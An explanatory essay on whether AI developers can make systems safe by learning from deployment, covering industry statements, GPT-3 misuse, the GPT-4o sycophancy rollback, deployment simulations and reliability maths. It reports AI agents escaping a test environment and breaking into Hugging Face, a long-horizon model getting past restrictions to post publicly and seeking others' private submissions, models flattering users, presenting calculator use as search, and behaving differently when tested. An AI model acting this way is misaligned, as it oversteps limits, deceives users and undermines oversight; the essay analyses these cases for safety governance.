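# Can AI developers make their systems safe on their own by learning from deployment?

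## The argument and its four premises

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems have two main ways to find out whether a system is safe. They can test it before release, and they can release it, watch what happens, and change it when something goes wrong. Most large developers do both. Some people in the industry argue that companies learn so much from release, and have such good reasons to act on what they learn, that governments don't need to compel them to make their products safe.

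Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive and chairman of Google, made this argument on the NBC programme *Meet the Press* in May 2023. "There's no one in the government who could get it right," he said, adding that he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", as excerpted in Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?*. His main reason was that people outside the industry cannot understand what is possible. He also worried that governments write early rules too restrictively, according to Hetzner's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. His alternative was an agreement among "the key players" not to race to the bottom, which would still require companies to act together.

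OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), published some weeks earlier, describes the practice more fully. The company wrote that it tests its systems before release, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse the technology. It therefore releases new systems "to a steadily broadening group of people", monitors them for misuse and improves them as it goes.

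Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the theme at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, when recent events had made the argument harder to defend. Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, had just asked the industry to slow development of its most advanced models, and in July OpenAI's own software agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Altman said he was "very confident in our company's ability — our industry's ability — to do this safely", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026).

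### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability at its time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but stopped being one long ago. Such models can do harm through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm a person causes by using the system for a bad purpose, such as fraud. Misalignment is when the system itself behaves in ways its developers or users don't intend, which can happen without a malicious user. The Hugging Face break-in began when a model under test got out of its test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* that Altman called the break-in the worst accident OpenAI has seen. OpenAI's 2023 statement is mostly about misuse, and how much of its reasoning applies to misalignment is an open question.

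A safeguard is any measure that blocks, detects or limits harmful use or behaviour. Examples include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts and banning some of them. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before anyone outside the test uses it.

"Staged release" and "iterative deployment" are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. In a staged release, the developer gradually gives more people access to the same model, or publishes it in increasingly large versions. In iterative deployment, the developer also learns from each step and changes the system, or the rules for its use, before taking the next. A company that widened access from a thousand users to a million without changing either would have staged its release without iterating. The deployment feedback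 loop is the whole cycle of releasing a system, observing it, detecting a failure, fixing it and releasing the system more widely.

The remaining terms concern who makes the rules. Self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce the rules for their own conduct, singly or through a joint body. Wong's examples in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* range from doctors and lawyers to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram and depends on Meta for its funding. In AI, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded a joint body for frontier systems. Wong grants that companies can write such rules faster than legislatures and adapt them more easily, but she objects that the people who write them do not answer to the public. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body still writes and enforces the rules, but they bind its members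 and a public authority oversees the body. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that courts or regulators enforce. "Outside compulsion" covers both supervised self-regulation and statutes, since a company cannot opt out of either.

### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Discovery: real use reveals failures that tests miss, and the developer sees them best.
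2. Repair: the developer can fix these failures quickly, and the fixes hold.
3. Carry-over: the harm done before a fix is bearable, and the lessons apply to the next system.
4. Motive: the developer has reason enough of its own to do all this.

Therefore, no outside compulsion is needed.

The argument is a reconstruction from what several people have said. They defend different parts of it, and no one person has set it out in this order.

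The discovery premise claims that use reveals what tests miss and that the developer sees failures best. OpenAI can cite its own record for the first claim. In June 2020 it began to let outside developers build applications on its models through an API, a programming interface that keeps the model itself in the company's hands. Looking back on two years of this, OpenAI wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, argued for the second claim in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026), saying, "Only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab." That may well be right, but the developer's advantage comes from access at least as much as from skill, and an outsider with the same records might see just as much.

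Developers can repair a model after release only if they keep control of it. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI said that offering its most capable models through its own services and API lets it monitor for misuse, act on it and build safeguards that respond to what people actually do. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, to respond to requests for disallowed content. This figure gives limited support because it is the company's own and doesn't show how well the refusals hold up against people who keep trying. OpenAI also didn't say how much of the improvement came from lessons learned in use and how much from the more than six months of work on GPT-4 before release.

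On carry-over, Altman has been more open than most about the harm to expect. "I do think that some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," he said at the September conference, as reported in The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). The following month he went further, saying he was unwilling to give up the benefits of AI for a guarantee of no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad (Wheatley, *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, 2026). Weighing gains against losses in this way makes sense for losses that a society can add up and absorb. Altman makes an exception for "really catastrophic risks", and wants action to protect against them.

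The other half of the carry-over premise is about learning. Altman's model is aviation, where investigators study each accident to make the next aircraft safer. In remarks that appear in Financial Express' *‘Trust us’*, he explained that an industry that learns quickly from small accidents may never have large ones, and that he was not likening the Hugging Face incident to a plane crash. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has drawn a similar comparison with jet engines. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the general principle that, as long as progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

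Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is the clearest advocate of the motive premise. In a September 2026 post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, he wrote that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", and so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also argued that companies face liability when their systems cause harm. He gave an example from his own company: Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked its rivals to do the same. The delay is decent evidence that a company will sometimes act on such motives, but it is only one example, and the company chose it.

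### An everyday case

A hypothetical fraud shows how the premises work together. Suppose a company has checked before release that its chat model refuses to write phishing messages, the fake notices that criminals use to steal passwords and card numbers. A few weeks later, some fraudsters find that the model will write a polite reminder from a courier about an unpaid customs fee of two dollars. No single request looks suspicious, because real couriers send such reminders. But forty new accounts ask for the same reminder in nine languages, each with a different web link, and that pattern reveals the fraud. No tester had thought of this, so its discovery depends on logs that only the company has.

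The company repairs the fault within a week by banning the accounts, adding a filter and training the model on examples of the trick, and the fraudsters do not find a rewording that works. In the meantime a few hundred people lose small sums, which their banks can refund. The company adds the courier message to the tests for its next model, which turns out to be open to much the same trick, so the lesson carries over. No regulator has to order any of this. The company has a motive to act because a newspaper has connected its name with the fraud, business customers have started to ask questions, and its lawyers are worried about a lawsuit.

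The argument fails if the story changes slightly. If the fraudsters use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer has no logs to search and no accounts to ban. If no newspaper reports the fraud, the company may lose very little by ignoring it. Zuckerberg's point about customers does not help much here, because the fraudsters are customers who got exactly what they asked for from the model, while the people who lost their money were never customers.

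The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true, which is less likely than the plausibility of each one may suggest. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. That figure is only illustrative, because the premises are not independent (a company with a strong motive will also look harder for problems and fix them faster). The premises must also be true of every developer whose systems could do serious harm, not only the most careful one. OpenAI recognized this in 2023, when it wrote that policymakers and companies would have to govern AI worldwide "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

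### The weak form and the strong form

Much of the public debate conflates two claims. The weak claim is that deployment is one necessary source of knowledge about safety, because a developer that never released anything would stay ignorant of some failures. The strong claim is that developers who learn from deployment can make their systems safe on their own, without anyone compelling them. The first half of the discovery premise is enough to support the weak claim, but the strong claim requires all four premises. A company that shows how it caught some unforeseen abuse after release therefore supports the weak claim but adds little support for the strong one.

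OpenAI defended only the weak form in April 2023. In the same statement, it described "rigorous testing" before any release and the use of outside experts. It also wrote that "Regulation is needed to ensure that such practices are adopted", which is hard to reconcile with the strong form. In 2026 the company itself called for binding rules.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, states the strong form plainly. "The market forces are already there. We don't need any new laws," he said at the San Francisco conference, as quoted in CBS News' *Dreamforce 2026 conference kicks off in San Francisco* (2026). He calls safety "an engineering problem" and, in ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026), proposes that a company without confidence in its product should not release it. A prudent company would do this, but Huang assumes that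 companies under competitive pressure will too, which is the point at issue in the motive premise.

The word "new" in his remark also matters, because liability law is already a form of outside compulsion, and Zuckerberg relies on it when he argues that labs have reason enough to be careful. Defenders of the strong form now argue that markets and existing law are enough. Zuckerberg's position is somewhat softer than Huang's. He was answering calls for a coordinated slowdown rather than a statute, and he supports the use of independent evaluators. Benioff's position is in between. He would let each company choose its own pace and hold it accountable through product liability, as car makers are for defects, but he declined to tell Herrera whether governments should regulate AI companies.

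It is harder to tell which form of the argument Altman holds. His sentence of September 2026 sounds like the strong form, and in *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, a Chinese account of the same talk, 赵 reports him as maintaining that AI companies can improve their models safely without outside compulsion. But those are the reporter's words, and Altman's own comparison counts against them. He credited the safety of air travel partly to federal agencies. According to The News International, he held up the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board as models, and airlines cannot opt out of either. By October, in the interview that Wheatley reports, he agreed with Amodei that AI needs regulation but disagreed about how heavy it should be. He seems confident in the industry, but not to the point of thinking it needs no regulation.

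Schmidt's view was never as absolute as the NBC excerpts suggest, and it changed. In March 2023 he had called an agreement between government and companies critical, as Fortune (2023) reported. Two days after the NBC broadcast, in an interview mostly about AI and social media on CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023), he wanted the industry to do "a little self-reflection" and the government to be "a bit more aggressive". In late November he told an audience in Washington that the guardrails companies add to their products "aren't enough" to control abilities that could endanger humanity within five to ten years. According to Axios (2023), he recalled that it took 18 years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to reach a treaty on nuclear tests, and said that there was not that much time now. He proposed an international body of experts modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel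 on Climate Change. Such a body can only advise, so he was still not calling for legislation, but he no longer seemed to think that the companies' own boundaries were enough. In remarks that MIT Sloan published, he also questioned the pact among key players that he had recommended on NBC, asking how anyone would get chief executives who are "driven by revenue" to agree on anything.

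## What real use reveals that testing misses

Real use reveals failures that tests miss, and developers have published good evidence of this. It is less clear whether developers see these failures better than anyone else. They hold records that nobody else has, but some of the harm falls on people who never appear in them.

### How the loop works

The deployment feedback loop begins with a small group of users. OpenAI first offered GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, as a private beta, and did the same with InstructGPT, a later series trained to follow users' intentions, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It reviewed what these customers used the models for and capped how much text they could generate and how fast.

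Monitoring usually turns up more complaints and odd results than anyone can investigate, so the staff have to decide which reports point to a real fault, how serious it is, and whether it lies in the model or in the rules around it. They turn the serious cases into tests for every later version and change the safeguards. If the changed system does well on the new tests, the company admits more users, who bring uses the earlier group never thought of, and the cycle starts again.

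The loop can fail at any of these steps. If the first users are much like the company's own staff, they won't try the unusual things that a wider public would. If the staff mistake reports of a real fault for routine complaints, nobody writes a test for it.

Developers need to learn from deployment because ordinary tests have known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes three. Test writers cannot think of every way a model might go wrong. They also tend to pick prompts that resemble past failures, so their results are a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use. Finally, models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort real conversations from tests, the model labelled almost all the conventional test material as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations.

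*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will later have. Most tests also examine a model on its own, although in use it may work with people and other models.

### Two years of GPT-3

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers, it had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are organized campaigns to spread misleading political content. It had also prepared for people using Codex, its programming model, to write malware. The actual misuse was more varied. Some customers used GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products, and others used it to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be. By March 2022 it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors"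 who tried to misuse the model.

One of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-3 rested on a wrong guess. OpenAI limited the length of the model's output because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on violations of its policies. Its staff began to suspect that short posts, which draw attention to misleading content, could be more dangerous.

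OpenAI had made a specific prediction, built a safeguard on it, and learned from use that the safeguard did little. This is better evidence for the discovery premise than the hundreds of actors the company caught, because that number leaves out any it missed. In the same post, OpenAI wondered which incidents it might still be failing to detect.

The company also found that academic benchmarks often did not resemble the misuse it was seeing. Some used multiple-choice questions, for example, while customers were using the model to generate free text. OpenAI wrote its own measures of toxic output and trained classifiers, programs that label text by type, to find content that broke its rules. It later used both to improve its models' training data.

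Even a tester who thinks of medical spam can't tell from a test how many people will try it. The point about frequency is therefore harder to dispute than the examples. A sceptic could fairly object that medical spam is easy to imagine, and that anyone who had run an email service would have warned OpenAI about it.

### From a private beta to 500 million users

By the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, all with the same default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, an update can reach more people in a day than GPT-3 reached in its whole private beta.

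In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's standard tests looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

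OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT's model on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* records that users complained the model was sycophantic, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about a day. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also learned that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.

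The feedback loop was fast here, but the small group of early users had made matters worse. People often like flattery, so the A/B test counted the fault as an improvement. Human testers had given some warning of the fault, but the company overruled them on the strength of automated tests and A/B results. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considers this the biggest mistake. The episode therefore shows the company's failure to heed a warning as much as the limits of testing.

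OpenAI has since found a way to build tests from real use. In its deployment simulation, staff take recent conversations, remove identifying details, delete the last reply and have the new model write a replacement. Another model checks the replacements for 20 kinds of bad behaviour to forecast how often they will occur after release. Staff later compare the forecasts with the rates in real traffic. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7.

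In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues could compare their simulation with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts in 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the prompts in 7. Over all 20 categories, however, the simulation did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that nothing would change.

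The method's largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of the error to an imperfect copy of the model's working environment, which they expect to improve. When they applied the method to GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, they concluded that it would have revealed the problem before release.

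Developers can now catch some failures before release that they would once have learned about from users, by testing new systems on earlier users' conversations. This testing still depends on deployment, because that is where the conversations come from. It cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it works less well when a new product changes what people do. For example, old chats are a poor guide to how a system that works alone for days will behave.

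### A model built for long tasks

In 2026, OpenAI had a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company let staff use it on a limited scale and monitored what happened, but did not release it to the public (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

The model behaved in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. In one run, it was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but it got past the restrictions on its working environment and submitted them to the public site of a contest in training small language models. In another, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept going. Checking single actions was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something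 nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, and it made long sessions easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

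In this case, use clearly revealed what tests had missed, and a company relying only on its old evaluations would have widened access too early. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. It comes from OpenAI itself, which reports neither a catch rate nor the number of cases replayed. The replays also did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, so a replay without incident might mean only that the model had not tried the same thing again.

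OpenAI describes the actions the monitor missed as low in severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran, which seems to have been partly luck. OpenAI's assurance about the weeks since then covers limited use of a single model, and OpenAI published it in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in.

The episode also shows that a developer can learn from use without a public release, since OpenAI learned all this from its own staff. Internal use, however, is the hardest kind for outsiders to check. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

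Part of the episode did happen in public. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's submission to the contest, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. They could not see that OpenAI had told the model not to post there, which was what made the submission a failure.

### What only the developer holds

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained their models on, what safety problems arose during development and how the models did on internal tests. Developers also hold logs of what their systems did. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, treats these logs as the primary source on how a system behaves in practice. Outside evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)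 notes that developers decide whether to allow even this.

A study by two OpenAI researchers helps show how much of the developer's advantage comes from access and how much from skill. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the deployment simulation using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to their release. Five recent OpenAI models wrote new final replies, and the researchers compared the rate of bad behaviour in those replies with the rate in OpenAI's private traffic.

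For three recent models, the old public chats predicted the private rates to within a factor of about three on average. They even elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the models' private reasoning, which outsiders generally cannot see, the average error for misalignment grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it became much harder to detect whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

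An outsider with the right method can therefore get a rough view of ordinary chat failures from public data two or three years old. This counts against the idea that only developers have the skill to find them. Public data is much less useful for studying failures of agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. In the six categories closest to agent work, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest, because WildChat consists mostly of short conversations. There is no good public substitute for the developer's own records in this area, which is also where the 2026 failures occurred.

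A developer's advantage also applies only to its own products. Sheahan and Carroll note that the leading companies cannot share private conversations with one another, so each has only an outsider's view of its rivals' systems.

### Three kinds of information

A developer does not have all the information needed to judge whether its system is safe. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about deployed systems into three kinds, and Ziosi and colleagues use the same division to describe the gaps in 2026.

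| Kind of information | What it covers | Who usually has it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration and model usage | Which industries and applications use a model, where and how much | The model host, which runs the model on its servers | Some developers publish broad statistics, but disclosure is limited |
| Application usage | What people do with a particular product and how it responds | The application developer | Companies collect it inconsistently, and privacy limits sharing |
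| Impact and incidents | Harm, near misses and wider social effects | Scattered among affected people, surveys and public databases | Reporting is mostly voluntary |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so it has the first two kinds of information. With Duolingo Max, a language-learning product built on GPT-4, the application developer receives the learners' data. The host also processes that data, but its customers expect privacy. Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, on its cloud servers. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, any logs they keep are spread over thousands of places.

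The claim that the developer sees best is therefore mostly right about ChatGPT, but it gets weaker the less a deployment resembles ChatGPT. Organizations that deploy other companies' models know the setting but rarely have the information they would need from the developer to test the system in it, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. The setting matters a great deal to safety. In their example, the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening might call for an independent evaluation.

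### What the logs leave out

An AI system can affect third parties who never use it, such as job applicants. Suppose an employer uses a model to score CVs, and it marks applicants down for having foreign names. Each log contains a CV and a score, and looks like thousands of other logs. The applicants have never had an account with the developer and may not know that a model read their applications. Finding the bias requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, which takes hiring records that the developer doesn't have.

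If many employers use the same few systems to screen applicants, the same person may be rejected repeatedly, a risk that Stein and colleagues also raise. Each employer sees only its own rejection, and if the employers use models from different companies, no developer sees the pattern either. Fraud can escape notice in the same way when a criminal writes the messages with one company's model and builds the fake website with another's.

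Logs can be misleading about harm even when the person harmed is a user. During the GPT-4o episode, a log might have recorded a user describing a reckless plan, the model praising it and the user clicking the thumbs-up button, but not what the user did next. OpenAI had added thumbs-up clicks to the model's training as a sign of good answers, and it believes they helped cause the problem.

Privacy further limits what developers can see, often for good reason. Williams and colleagues excluded from their study temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI may still monitor some of that traffic in other ways. But customers may prefer a company that monitors them less, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) warns that this gives competing developers a commercial reason to offer less monitoring.

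Outsiders also miss problems. Public incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that these reports may reflect what attracts attention more than what is frequent or severe. For example, a journalist is more likely to hear about a chatbot making a bizarre threat than about a system producing ten thousand slightly unfair scores.

### Faults that users noticed first

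Twice in 2025 and 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed faults before the company had confirmed them. In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from ordinary complaints, and it began investigating only in late August. It then found three separate bugs, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

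The company's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers looking for the fault could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become less intelligent and more forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes, one of which repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning when it should have done so once. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. Unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug in most staff sessions, and Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. Internal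 deployment can miss problems that the public encounters, because a company's staff may be using a slightly different product.

These faults affected quality, and the company's accounts do not describe serious harm to anyone. Users could tell that something was wrong, but only Anthropic could trace it to a routing error or a few lines of code. Anthropic says the 2026 repairs were possible because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples online. Unlike the rejected job applicant, those users were paying attention to a product they relied on and had a button for complaints.

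## How much a record of use can prove

Users found Anthropic's bugs because they kept running into them. A fault that appears once in a million uses is much harder to learn about, and a company that has seen no failures still has to decide how much that record proves. Reliability engineers worked on both problems decades before ChatGPT. Their results lend some support to learning from deployment, but only under conditions that AI systems often don't meet.

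### What a clean record is worth

Let p be the probability that a system fails in a single use, and suppose it has been used n times without a failure. Each use succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n.

A clean record is evidence against a high failure rate p, because a high rate would make such a record very unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would have produced the record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n × p ≈ 3. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 3/n.

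After a million uses without a failure, a company can claim that its system fails at most three times per million uses. At a billion uses a day, that rate allows up to 3,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the company can't establish that from the record alone.

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, that later uses resemble the earlier ones in kind and proportion, and that the company would have noticed any failure. A chatbot company can't safely make any of these assumptions.

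*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar result by treating probability as a degree of belief. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. If we count uses instead of hours, a program that has worked a million times without failing has about one chance in a thousand of getting through the next billion uses without a failure.

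An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons, not from the record. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but is prepared to test for only a thousand hours, more or less has to believe the program will meet that target before the test begins.

### From a pilot to a launch

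Suppose a system's true failure rate is one in a million. A pilot of 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of showing no failures, since (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90. If the system is then launched and used 100 million times, it will fail about 100 times, even if the testers made no mistakes and the new users behave just like the old ones.

| Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
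|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 100 million | Almost certain | 100 |

The table also shows how staged release can limit failures. A company that goes from 100,000 uses to a million and then to ten million can probably stop after the failure has occurred only a handful of times. This works only if someone notices one bad reply among a million before the next stage begins. OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic update in only two days.

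### Forecasting failures before they occur

Developers may be able to learn more from a small test than the number of bad answers. An ordinary test records whether a model gave a bad answer to each request. But a model's answers vary between attempts, and a request it refuses today might get a bad answer on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the chance that each request gets a bad answer, which they call the elicitation probability. Two requests can both get no bad answers in an ordinary test even though the chance is 1 in 10,000 for one and 1 in a billion for the other.

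Their method ranks the requests in a test by elicitation probability and tracks how the highest values grow with the number of requests. In a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% indicates the worst to expect among 100 requests, and the top 0.1% indicates the worst to expect among 1,000. If the growth is regular, the researchers can extend it to estimate the worst among 100,000. To get a straight line, they convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and plot it against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, though not in every case.

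The researchers' main test of misuse used requests for instructions on making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests from each prompt. For four Anthropic models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A large relative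 error matters less, though, when both the forecast and the true value are tiny.

The method is promising, but the test was easy. The "deployment" was a larger sample of the same machine-written requests. Jones and colleagues assume that real requests will come from the same distribution as the test and that attackers do not adapt. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword as a stand-in for useful instructions. The pilot in the example above also had more requests than the 90,000 used here.

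OpenAI's deployment simulation has nearly the opposite strengths, since it starts from real conversations but misses very rare behaviour.

### When every failure leads to a repair

The case for iterative deployment is that the company repairs the faults it finds as well as watching for them, and a theorem supports this case. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how unreliable a program can still be after its makers have removed every fault that has appeared.

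Suppose a program has N distinct faults at release, each with its own rate λ of failures per use. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that people keep using the program in the same way, so these rates never change. They also assume that the makers detect and correct a fault the first time it causes a failure, and that removing one fault doesn't affect the others. Their derivation has four steps.

1. A fault stays hidden through t uses with probability e^(−λt), where e is the constant 2.718. This is the continuous version of (1 − p)^n.
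2. The fault can cause failures later only if it is still there, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after t uses is λ × e^(−λt).
3. This contribution is small if λ is very low, because the fault hardly ever matters, and small if λ is very high, because the makers have almost certainly found the fault. Its slope with respect to λ is e^(−λt) × (1 − λt), which is zero at λ = 1/t, so the contribution peaks there.
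4. At the peak, the contribution is 1/(e × t). No fault can contribute more than that, whatever its rate, so all N together contribute at most N/(e × t).

With 100 faults and a million uses, the bound is 100/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 37 failures per million uses. After ten million uses it falls to 3.7 per million.

This is the best formal case for the deployment feedback loop. The company needs only an estimate of N, without knowing which faults its system has or how often each one causes a failure. The bound keeps falling as long as people use the system. Unlike the 3/n rule, it also applies to a record that contains failures, provided the company repaired the faults that caused them.

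The bound limits the expected failure rate, so an unlucky company could do worse. But most companies should do better, because the worst case occurs only if each of the 100 faults causes a failure about once in a million uses. If the faults' failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is too pessimistic by a factor of about 4.2, which would reduce the 37 to 9. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later found a less pessimistic bound for a spread of rates that earlier research had suggested is common.

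The original paper also compares the bound with the records of real programs. In an experiment on three programs with 31 known faults in total, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum, and the worst exception came from a faulty correction. Telephone switches in the field sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound. Their reliability dropped again late in the record, apparently because engineers were installing switches at new sites, where different configurations and habits of use may have triggered new faults. A company that opens a chatbot to a new group of users should expect a similar drop in reliability.

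These comparisons are encouraging, but they are not forecasts made in advance. For the switches, N was set at 1.5 times the number of faults already known.

For a language model, it is not obvious what should count as one of the N faults. The answer depends partly on how widely each repair generalizes. If one round of training deals with thousands of rewordings of a harmful request at once, N may be small enough for the bound to be useful. But if every rewording is a separate fault, a chatbot may be close to an extreme case that Bishop and Bloomfield mention, a program with infinitely many, infinitely small faults, whose failure rate would stay the same however many of them its makers corrected.

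### Where the assumptions give way

The theorem assumes that the makers remove each fault after its first failure, which real repairs don't always achieve. If each fault has to cause d failures before the makers identify and remove it, the bound becomes N × d/(e × t). With ten failures per fault, the bound in the example rises from 37 per million to 370 per million.

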